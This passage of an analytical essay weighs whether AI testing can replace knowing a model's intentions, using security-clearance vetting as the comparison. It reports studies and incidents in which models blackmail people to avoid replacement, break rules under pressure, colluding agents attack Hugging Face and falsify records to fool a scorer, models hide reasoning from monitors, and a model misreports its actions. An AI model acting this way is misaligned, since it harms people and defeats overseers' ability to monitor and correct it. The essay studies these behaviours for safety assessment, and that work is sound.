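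The four-version design is the natural way to find out whether the threat of replacement or the conflict of aims causes the blackmail. The answer matters because if the threat alone causes it, a promise to keep the old model might prevent it. The promise would do much less about a conflict of aims, since the new model would still be making the decisions.

Anthropic went on to study what it calls agentic misalignment, and found frontier models taking harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Its later test suite had three families of scenarios, which gave a model an incentive to blackmail someone, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes.

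### Deadlines, threats and a tool that always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) ran pressure tests on a much larger scale, combining each of 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure to make 5,874 tasks. Each scenario gives an agent a job in biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity or "self-proliferation", which includes copying itself or gathering its own resources. The dangerous tools are dummies, so no harm results if the agent chooses to use them.

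Two tools can supposedly finish the job. One is safe. The other is dangerous, and the agent's instructions forbid it and spell out the damage it would cause. But the researchers rigged the safe tool so that it never works. Each time the agent tries it, an error message appears and blames a fault that the agent can't repair. The agent then receives up to 12 messages urging it to finish, each more insistent than the last. The senders rise from automated notices to executives and board members. In any one run, all the messages apply the same kind of pressure:

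- Time: the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour.
- Money: a slight fall in revenue becomes near-bankruptcy.
- Self-preservation: rumours that the company will replace the agent become near-certainty.
- Power: offers of influence grow to cover almost the whole organisation.
- Resources: the agent loses computing power, memory and reliable data.
- Oversight: people review fewer and fewer of the agent's actions, until almost nobody would catch it.

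The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or has received every message. The previous section described the AI counterpart of debt as a strong objective that the agent cannot meet by permitted means, and this setup is close to that.

Averaged over 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6 percent of scenarios before any pressure message arrived and in 46.9 percent by the end. All six kinds of pressure raised the rate. Rates varied greatly between models, as these seven show. The last column is calculated as explained below.

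| Model | No pressure | After all pressure messages | Expected from 13 equal chances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 65% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | over 99% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | over 99% |

General ability poorly predicted these rates. The correlation between a model's score and its standing in a popular chatbot ranking was only about 0.10.

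The agents misbehaved even though they could identify the tools they were forbidden to use. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use those tools, the models answered no in more than 99 percent of cases. An assessor would therefore have learned almost nothing about which models would break the rule from an interview, a standard part of a background investigation. The agents' most common justification afterwards was that the task required them to use the tools.

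When the researchers gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names, the average rate of misuse rose from 46.9 to 64.2 percent, and o4-mini's rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent. For example, a tool whose name began with "force privilege escalation" got a name about enabling access to a log. The tools worked exactly as before, and the instructions still named each one and described the harm. Some models that look disciplined seem to be reacting largely to alarming words.

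### How much of the rise is pressure?

The scores are cumulative, which makes the effect of pressure hard to measure. An agent under no pressure has one round in which to misbehave, while an agent that receives every message has 13. A rate that counts misuse in any round would go up even if the messages had no effect.

The last column of the table gives a rough idea of how much repetition alone would contribute. If an agent has the same independent chance *p* of using the forbidden tool in each round, its chance of using it at least once in 13 rounds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^13. For GPT-4o, *p* is 4.7 percent and the result is about 47 percent, almost exactly the measured rate. Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash had a measured rate well above the one calculated this way.

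This calculation overstates the effect of repetition, because an agent probably resists some scenarios every time and gives way easily in others. Pressure may still make agents more likely to misbehave, but the rise from 18.6 to 46.9 percent doesn't by itself show that it more than doubled that tendency.

The timing is better evidence that pressure had an effect, since more than 90 percent of GPT-4o's misuse came immediately after a pressure message. But the timing is still ambiguous, because each message also restarted an agent that had stopped trying, and GPT-4o had given up on the task in about half of all rounds. A control group could receive 12 neutral reminders to continue instead. If those agents used the forbidden tool nearly as often, persistence would explain most of the rise, rather than the threats and deadlines.

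An agent also could not end the pressure by declaring that it would not go on. Sehwag and colleagues counted such a declaration as safe behaviour, but the simulation still sent the next, more urgent message. An engineer whose manager answered every refusal with a harsher demand might also give in eventually, and we would partly blame the manager.

### What has changed in newer models

All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates are mainly of historical interest. In a 2026 follow-up to its work on agentic misalignment, Anthropic reported substantial progress since then on the original blackmail tests, so the 84 percent figure no longer fairly describes Claude models in that scenario.

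The follow-up tested agents in a wider range of simulated workplaces and found subtler misbehaviour. In four case studies, agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human proxy. Because the researchers were searching for failures, the cases show that such behaviour is possible but not how often it occurs. It may still matter more than blackmail to an office that uses AI agents, since a victim notices a blackmail threat but may not notice an altered record.

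Anthropic's system cards for its 2026 models report a similar mixture. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 better than Opus 4.7 on most measures of alignment, with far fewer reckless and destructive actions. It was also much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rates Mythos 5 as about as well aligned as Opus 4.8 and slightly less so than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. Researchers who inspected its internal activity concluded that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

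That last finding resembles what Sehwag and colleagues saw in older models, which broke rules they could state correctly. For an assessor, this is more serious than ignorance of the rule. Under Guideline K, an adjudicator asks whether an engineer who mishandled a document had proper training, because training can fix ignorance. Training is much less likely to help somebody who knew the rule and broke it to please her boss.

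Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 behaves better than other developers' models. Anthropic is judging its own product, so a buyer would want someone else to check the claim.

### Models that recognise a test

A lower rate of misconduct in a test is good news only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. Models with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize that they are being tested, may not. A model that spots a staged scenario may behave better than usual, much as a person may drive more carefully when they know an investigator is watching.

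Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 in its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios, according to the model's system card, which the programmer Willison quotes. The model had often said that it was in a test. The scenarios were all variants of three basic stories, so Anthropic expected that the model recognised them even when it did not say so. Anthropic therefore did not trust the model's behaviour in these tests to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also shown clear signs of recognising tests.

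A model's ability to recognise tests could make its measured rate of misconduct misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs when it recognises a test and in 20 percent when it takes the situation to be real. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, its measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 5 percent. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 95 percent of tests, the measured rate falls to about 2 percent. The developer would report that misconduct had fallen by more than half, even though the successor would behave no better in real use.

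Separating the runs by whether the model's output calls the situation a test or real may not solve this. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, which would put that run in the wrong group. A model might also call a situation real because it is already inclined to take it seriously, so the two groups may differ in other ways too.

Recent models seem to often recognise when they are being tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 did, but could often tell tests from real use without saying so. He predicted that later versions would get better at telling the difference and mention it less. He also agreed with Anthropic that the problem was not yet distorting test results much.

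The prediction about silence has not clearly come true. Zvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this version mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos did on Anthropic's main measure. Petri, an automated testing tool, gave the opposite result, and Anthropic seemed confident that Petri was wrong. Because the two measures disagree about the direction of change, an assessor can't rely much on either. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 both show significant awareness of tests and reasoning about being graded, and that they don't always put this into words. It still judges the overall risk from misalignment to be very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview.

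### Are the scenarios too artificial?

Sceptics can object that these experiments exaggerate the danger. Real offices rarely tell an assistant that it will be replaced and also give it material for blackmail. When real software fails, an agent's manager would usually accept that it has failed. If an experiment removes every acceptable option, the rate of unacceptable behaviour partly reflects the design of the scenario.

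The objection is right about frequency. How often misconduct happens in use depends on two numbers:

(share of tasks that create the situation) × (rate of misconduct in that situation)

A pressure test estimates how often an AI misbehaves in a given situation, but not how often that situation arises. If a blackmail scenario arose once in 100,000 tasks, an agent that resorted to blackmail 84 percent of the time would do so less than once, on average, in those tasks. A less dramatic failure would matter more if one task in 100 tempted the agent to alter a record and it did so 1 percent of the time, because it would then alter 10 records in the same 100,000 tasks.

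But artificial tests can also make a model seem better behaved than it is, because staged situations are easier to recognise. Sehwag and colleagues used fixed messages and dummy tools, and suggest that pressure that adapted to the agent's replies might produce more misconduct. The best reply to the objection is a test in which agents did real damage to a company that was not part of the test.

### Seven hundred agents and a check that did not exist

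In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents at once. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets.

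METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains what seems to have driven the agents. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, without payment, reading the agents' messages and reasoning. Many agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the practice programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Many agents that realised their task was impossible looked for a way to cheat rather than fail honestly.

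The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read about the benchmark and believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. Over several days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and tried several approaches. Some thought Hugging Face might hold useful clues. Starting on 11 July, they broke into its systems and reached private databases and code.

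The agents were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had never switched on. They could have submitted their flags on the first evening and received full marks.

No outsider had bribed, threatened or tricked these agents. They knew that the attack was outside their task, and METR found that they recognised it as unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help one another. A vulnerability assessment that looked for foreign influence over them would have found none. The guideline closest to what they did is Guideline M, which covers unauthorised use of computer systems.

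The agents did pressure one another, however. Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task to get information for the rest, and recruiters pressed hard when agents hesitated. One agent that gave in reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated messages from other agents as legitimate instructions. This pressure is a partial exception to the idea that there was no manipulation, although the manipulators were other copies with the same objective.

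Opportunity also mattered a lot. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the message board. Of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly took part. Anyone testing these models one at a time could have missed this behaviour, because it depended on agents finding one another.

Pistillo and colleagues had given a similar warning in June, noting that researchers had seen models covertly widen their own access and that behaviour which helps an AI avoid detection could make it a more harmful insider. METR found both. At least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained some faked results, all apparently small tests. The reasoning that METR read was always about fooling the scorer, never people, which is somewhat reassuring. But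 records falsified to fool the scorer also mislead any people who read them.

METR can say that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating, but the incident was not a controlled experiment, and nobody ran the same agents under the same conditions with only solvable tasks. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased and unusually persistent research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cybersecurity safeguards deliberately turned off. METR also had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, even though the same model was involved in the incident. METR caught these copies making errors and could not rule out that they had lied.

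The agents in this incident knew they were in a test and behaved worse because they were trying to get a passing score. The usual concern about evaluation awareness is the opposite, that a model will behave better when it knows it is being tested. Awareness of a test can therefore raise or lower the measured rate, depending on whether the model expects the tester to reward good conduct or just good results.

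*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent that acts against its operators because of a flaw from training, without any outside adversary. The survey compares such an agent to employees who have absorbed a slightly wrong version of their organisation's goals, whom it calls the most dangerous human insiders. This comparison fits the ExploitGym agents fairly well, though not Ana Montes, who served another country's goals. The agents were trying to do what their developer wanted, which was to pass a test of hacking skill. However, they misbehaved during a test, whereas the survey's definition covers agents that behave correctly until they leave testing.

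### Taking the pressure away

An adjudicator can clear an engineer whose problem has gone away, for instance because she has repaid her loan or told her husband about an affair. Similarly, a developer can reduce the pressure on a model by changing its situation, or train the model to respond better to pressure.

Anthropic is trying both with the threat of replacement. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the parameters of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences it has about future models. It did not promise to act on them. One stated reason is safety, since some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. (Anthropic also raised the more speculative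 possibility that models have interests that matter morally.)

In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models, and Anthropic responded to both. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

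Part of the pressure comes from the institution's own rules, as it did under the ban on gay employees, so the institution can reduce the danger by changing those rules. For example, a model that expects to be preserved has less to lose from retirement.

There are good reasons to doubt how far this will work. The promise can affect a model only if the model knows about it, from its training data or instructions, and believes it. An engineer can watch for years to see whether her employer punishes people who come forward, while a model usually starts each task with no such experience. The promise also does not resolve the conflict of aims. A model that objects to a successor with different values may not care much that a copy of itself has been stored. Anthropic presented the commitments as a first step and reported no measurement of their effect on behaviour.

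A second approach is to give the model an acceptable way to object. Claude Opus 4's preference for ethical means suggests that this could help, as does the situation of the 1950s official who could not report blackmail without losing his job. Pressure tests are well suited to measuring the effect, because researchers can run the same scenario with and without a person the agent can take its concerns to, and compare how often it misbehaves.

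The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test rather than to avoid retirement, so neither measure would have done much to stop them. OpenAI could have reduced the pressure to pass by removing the broken tasks, or by giving credit to an agent that correctly reported a task as impossible. That would be like helping an engineer with her debt before she looked for another way to pay it. But an agent with a persistent enough drive to score well might then report hard tasks as impossible, so OpenAI would still have to check the reports.

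## Can low vulnerability stand in for knowing what an AI intends?

Suppose an agency has tested a model thoroughly. Outsiders rarely manage to hijack it, and threats and deadlines barely change how it behaves. The agency still doesn't know whether the model has a hidden goal. One could argue that it doesn't need to know:

1. Nobody can reliably read an AI's intentions.
2. Institutions already trust people without reading their intentions. Agencies have cleared millions of people without any positive test for allegiance.
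3. Researchers can measure how susceptible an AI is to manipulation and pressure, and developers can reduce it.
4. Susceptibility should therefore decide whether an agency trusts an AI.

This is the substitution argument, since it puts low susceptibility in the place of knowledge about intentions.

The claim that susceptibility can be measured and reduced has good support. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Gray Swan, which ran the hijacking competitions, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from earlier rounds. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one attack succeeded was 8.5 percent, about two-thirds lower than the 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Nobody can retrain an engineer to reduce their susceptibility to bribery by that much. The other two premises are weaker, and the conclusion depends on both.

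### How well can auditors find something hidden?

People can, to some extent, read an AI's intentions. Alignment auditors investigate models for aims or behaviours that the developers did not intend, and researchers can measure how well auditors do this by planting something for them to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found a planted objective in an exercise that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025.

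Sheshadri and colleagues then ran a much larger version with an AI agent as the investigator. They made 56 variants of an open-weight model, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. One was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The models often revealed their hidden behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The investigator questioned a model at length and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

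The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. The average success rate was 22.2 percent on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. No tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points on these models.

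Tools that examine a model's internal activity did worse overall than the best conversational tools, though some helped a lot in particular cases. For instance, some models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In one set of tests, ordinary questioning revealed this in 1 of 16 runs, while a tool that describes internal activity in plain language helped reveal it in 14. Another tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, and success fell to 22.3 percent. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

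In one respect, these rates probably overstate how well auditors would do. The investigator knew there was something to find and had ten guesses, whereas a real auditor would have to decide whether anything was there at all. The experiment also doesn't measure how often the investigator would accuse a sound model. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow, deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in training. On the other hand, the investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable one might do better.

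Most of the planted behaviours also appear in conversation eventually. Flattery appears in almost every reply, and the investigator reliably found it just by talking to the model. A model waiting for a rare opportunity would give an auditor much less to notice. So the first premise is roughly right about hidden goals today, although auditors can sometimes learn a good deal.

### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

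Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is the closest thing researchers have to a direct view of a model's intentions. METR relied on it to explain why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI found that Astra's chains of thought were shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and more often left out the evidence that a monitor would need to catch misbehaviour. Astra was also much better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. OpenAI tested this by giving models a problem with an odd instruction about their reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

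In one example, Astra was asked which official had been known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about something else. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, and then it answered correctly. An investigator reading the chain of thought would have learned nothing about how Astra reached its answer.

This is evidence about Astra's abilities, not its intentions. Astra wrote about the desk because somebody told it to. In most of the tests where it evaded monitors, OpenAI had also told it to, though in some cases it tried after learning only that a monitor was present. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so harmful tasks that need a lot of written reasoning should still leave a trace. But Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning.

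Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, though, the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid its violation less skilfully. OpenAI concluded that Astra was no less inclined to hide it.

OpenAI does not know why Astra's control over its reasoning increased. It is fairly confident that it did not directly train the chain of thought to look good, and quite confident that the model's architecture is not the cause. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information repeatedly through the same parts of the network before producing text. Outside experts still worry about this architecture, mainly because they fear other companies will copy it and take it further, until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a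 former OpenAI researcher who forecasts the effects of advanced AI, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the field needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. The company has also promised not to let monitoring weaken further past some limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but its system card does not specify the limit.

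Astra is therefore harder to hijack than its predecessor but also harder to monitor. OpenAI treats monitoring as an extra layer of protection and the model's underlying alignment as the main one, for which it says "there is no substitute". Somebody who favours using low vulnerability in place of knowing what an AI intends could draw nearly the opposite conclusion and rely more on susceptibility, since developers can still measure it.

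### Who needs a push?

Clearance agencies trust people whose intentions they can't read, which is reasonable because almost everyone they clear is loyal and would betray secrets only under pressure from something like a debt, a grievance or a threat to a relative. At an illustrative rate of one spy in 80,000 clearance holders, even clearances granted at random would almost never go to a spy. Adjudicators are trying to make a very small risk smaller, and looking for these pressures is a sensible way to do it. The method fails with someone like Ana Montes, who had already sided with Cuba before she applied.

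A model whose training gave it a hidden goal would be in her position from the day it was deployed. It would need only an opportunity to act on that goal, without any bribe or threat. Whether the clearance precedent applies to AI therefore depends largely on how often training produces such models.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) gives the most thorough argument that low vulnerability might stand in for knowing what an AI intends. Carlsmith defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or other AIs. To scheme, a model must understand that it is in training and what the training rewards. It must also care about what happens after the period that training scores, and conclude that scoring well now will later help it, or other AIs, get the power to achieve what it wants.

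Carlsmith's main argument is that far more goals lead to good performance through scheming than without it. Suppose one model's goal is to prove as many theorems as possible, another's is to keep itself running, and a third's is something nobody has thought of. If good performance is a route to power, each of them has a reason to perform well, and a developer who looks only at their scores can't tell them apart from a model whose goal is to do its job. Training might therefore produce a schemer by chance, or turn a model into one because that is an easy way to improve its score.

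He put the probability at about 25 percent for a model that is goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat more capable than people, if developers train it with the standard methods of the time. He also says he was "just pulling a number from my gut", and many current models may not meet his conditions. But his estimate is more than 10,000 times the illustrative rate of espionage among clearance holders, so even if it was too high by a factor of 100, it would still be more than 100 times that rate.

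There are several good replies, most of which Carlsmith discusses himself:

- Faking might not protect the model's goal. Training keeps adjusting a model after it starts to play along, and the adjustments may change what it wants. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with a related objection: if a schemer behaves well whatever its goal is, nothing in training holds that goal in place, so it might drift.
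- Scheming takes extra work. The model has to reason about its long-term plan and watch for chances to act, which could cost it performance. Training would then favour models that simply do the task.
- Before a model understands its situation, training penalises a long-term goal whenever the goal lowers its score. Developers could look for such goals early and train against them.
- Counting goals can mislead. There may be many more scheming goals than honest ones, but that matters little if training selects strongly against schemers.

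These replies are reasons to think that scheming is less likely than the counting argument implies, and together they seem strong enough that nobody should treat it as the normal result of training. They don't help an agency decide whether a particular model is a schemer. One has also become weaker since 2023. Carlsmith suggested that developers could make scheming harder by forcing models to reason in text that people can read, but Astra depends on such text less than earlier models did.

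The best evidence on the other side is the misconduct that developers see. OpenAI says that misconduct in coding work generally comes from eagerness to finish the task and reading instructions too permissively. It reran 54,218 of its own staff's past coding tasks, replacing the original model with Astra. A monitor flagged 34 serious actions, such as using a credential without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no action that looked like part of a broader misaligned plan.

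When something happens zero times in *n* independent trials, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is about one task in 18,000. This bound also assumes that the monitor, which judged intentions by reading the chain of thought, would have recognised any such action. It covers only ordinary coding tasks, and a model waiting for access to something more valuable would have had little reason to act during them.

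### What a clean result is worth

Whether good test results can make up for not knowing a model's aims is partly a question of arithmetic. Let *s* be the share of systems with hidden goals that a test flags, and *f* the share of sound systems that it flags by mistake. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. After a system passes:

(odds of a hidden goal after a clean result) = (odds before the test) × (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

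Suppose that 100 of 1,000 systems have hidden goals, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that *s* is 80 percent and *f* is 20 percent. The test catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 180 of the other 900. That leaves 740 systems with clean results, of which 20 have hidden goals. A clean result therefore lowers the probability that a system has hidden goals from 10 percent to 2.7 percent.

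Now suppose that systems with hidden goals behave as well as sound ones when tested, so the test flags 20 percent of each group. It passes 80 systems with hidden goals and 720 sound ones, and the risk that a passing system has hidden goals is still 10 percent. The agency therefore learns nothing about hidden goals from a passing result.

A clean result could even be evidence that a system has hidden goals. A system that studies how its testers grade it might avoid the careless mistakes that sound systems make. If the test flagged only 5 percent of systems with hidden goals, it would pass 95 of the 100 along with the 720 sound ones, and the chance that a passing system has hidden goals would rise to 11.7 percent.

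| Share of hidden-goal systems flagged (*s*) | Share of sound systems flagged (*f*) | Risk after a clean result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 20% | 2.7% |
| 58% | 0% | 4.5% |
| 22% | 0% | 8.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 20% | 11.7% |

The second and third rows use detection rates from AuditBench, for the best tool and for the hardest models, and rely on the generous assumption that auditors never flag a sound system. They are only a rough guide, because those rates are for planted behaviours that the investigator knew existed. An audit with these detection rates would still leave roughly half to four-fifths of the original risk.

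Repeating the test helps only if the systems that passed did so by luck. If each test had an independent 80 percent chance of catching a hidden goal, two clean results would bring the risk down to about 0.7 percent. But if the 20 that passed did so because they recognised the test, they will pass again however many times an agency repeats it.

Apollo Research, one of the outside groups that tested Astra, seems to have reached much the same view of its own results. It believed that the low rates of misbehavior it found gave no substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days, and across its tests Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning the settings allowed. In terms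 of the formula, Apollo couldn't say that *s* was much larger than *f*.

The LessWrong commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* goes further and suggests that some of the better behaviour may be a warning sign, which would be the last row of the table. That's possible, but we would also expect the same behaviour if OpenAI's training had worked, and OpenAI built several of its tests after training had finished. In one of these, Astra never tried to get around a refusal by an automated safety reviewer, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5 percent of runs. The clean results are evidence that Astra is more reliable, but they can't establish whether it has a hidden goal.

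The same formula explains why clearance agencies can tolerate weak tests. If the risk before the investigation is one in 80,000 and the investigation reveals nothing about loyalty, it is still one in 80,000 afterwards. An AI developer has no comparable figure for the initial risk.

### Removing the sign and leaving the cause

An engineer who pays off her debts removes both a warning sign and the need for money behind it. A developer can remove an AI's warning sign far more easily, and may leave its cause in place. AuditBench did this deliberately by training models not to confess their hidden behaviours. Before this training, the models often admitted the behaviours. Afterwards they rarely did, but they still showed them more than the original model did. An assessor who relied on asking the models would have recorded a large improvement and missed the behaviour that remained.

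A developer could do the same thing by accident. If a model fails a pressure test and its developer trains it on similar scenarios until it passes, the model may have learned to respond better to pressure or to recognize these scenarios. The score would be the same either way. An assessor would need to know which tests the developer had trained on, and keep some that the developer had never seen.

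Copies of a model would share a hidden goal, just as they share a weakness to hijacking. Clearance holders can check one another only because their faults are mostly independent. Suppose an agency employs 1,000 engineers, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being disloyal. About ten will be disloyal, and the other 990 can notice odd behaviour and report it. If the agency instead uses 1,000 copies of one model that has a 1 percent chance of a hidden goal, the expected number of copies with the goal is still ten. But there is a 99 percent chance that none of them has it and a 1 percent chance that all of them do, which would leave no copy without the goal to report the others.

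The agency does gain something in return, because what it learns about one copy of the AI applies to all the others in the same setup. By contrast, it learns almost nothing about one engineer from a colleague's ten years of good work.

An assessment of an AI also goes out of date sooner than a clearance. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and had prepared and rejected a successor before the end of the month. An initial Top Secret clearance takes roughly six months. If an agency took that long to assess a model, its staff might no longer be using that version by the time it finished.

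An AI is in one respect a much better subject than any applicant, because assessors can examine it internally. OpenAI is looking into monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. If such a method became reliable, it would raise *s* even for models that behave perfectly in tests, which behavioural testing cannot do. But AuditBench suggests that current tools are still some way from being reliable. They also help less with the models that are hardest to audit, where on average they did slightly worse than plain conversation.

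### If every doubt counted against the AI

SEAD 4 requires adjudicators to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. If an agency applied that literally to AI, it could not approve any capable model, because nobody can rule out a hidden goal. Apollo's finding about Astra would be enough for a refusal, since it left open whether Astra has one.

Doubt about a human applicant has to rest on something in the file, such as a mother living in Moscow, because no file can prove loyalty. An agency could apply the same rule to AI and refuse a model only if tests had found something specific, but it would then approve a model that hid its goal well. This gap is tolerable for human applicants because the remaining risk is tiny, but nobody knows how large the risk is for AI.

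A more workable approach is to let the amount of acceptable doubt depend on what the model could damage. Suppose that giving a model access to some files brings a benefit *B* if it is sound and causes a loss *L* if it has a hidden goal and acts on it. If *p* is the chance of a hidden goal, access is worthwhile on average only if:

*L* ÷ *B* < (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

With a 10 percent chance of a hidden goal, access is worth granting only if the possible loss is less than 9 times the benefit. After a clean result on the good test above, the limit rises to 36 times. For a human applicant, at one in 80,000, it is almost 80,000 times. This calculation is simplified, and a rule that resolves doubt in favour of security would require a wide margin as well. But it shows why the same access might be reasonable for an engineer with a clean file and reckless for a model with equally clean results.

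It also suggests that an agency can reduce the possible loss when its tests are uninformative. SEAD 4 already allows this for people through conditional approval. A model might summarise foreign newspapers on similar terms, with a person approving anything it sends out. It would be much harder to set conditions for a model that writes the software guarding a classified network, because the harm from a single hidden flaw could outweigh all the work the model saved.

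Restricting a model's access protects against both a model that strangers hijack and one that would cause harm without outside influence, because it limits what either can do. This protection does not require the model to be hard to manipulate or its intentions to be known.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, GPT-6.1 did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

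An adjudicator would recognise both concerns. Misreporting one's own actions is close to what Guideline E covers, and exceeding one's permissions is close to what Guideline M covers. Neither concern is about vulnerability, because no outsider had pressured the model. OpenAI also did not need to know what GPT-6.1 intended. A model that misreports its work is unfit for release whether it has a hidden goal or is merely too eager to look successful. Similarly, the Navy could refuse Thomas Egan a clearance without deciding whether he was disloyal.

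Test conduct is therefore a better basis for refusing a model than for approving one. Bad conduct is a reason to refuse a model whatever the cause, but good conduct could come from either a sound model or one that hides its aims. GPT-6.1's failures are strong evidence that it was unreliable and, if anything, slight evidence against a carefully hidden plan, since a model with such a plan would have tried to pass.

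The case also shows that making a model safer in one way can make it worse in another. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that GPT-6.1 was better than its predecessor at avoiding "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within scope. A model trained never to give up may also try to get around restrictions it should obey.

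OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model. Nearly two months after the refusal, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A contractor's employee who loses a clearance case has to wait a year before she can reapply, and an adjudicator can look at her behavior during that year. Retraining can change a model much faster than a year changes a person, so two months is not suspiciously short. But the new version has no record of its own, so an assessor would have to ask whether OpenAI had found and removed the cause of the deception or had trained the model until the tests no longer showed the deception.

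OpenAI was also judging its own product. It gave up a commercially important launch date, which is some evidence that it took the tests seriously. But a contractor that sponsors an engineer for a clearance does not decide her case, and an agency considering Astra would similarly have good reason to want its own tests.

### When substitution is reasonable

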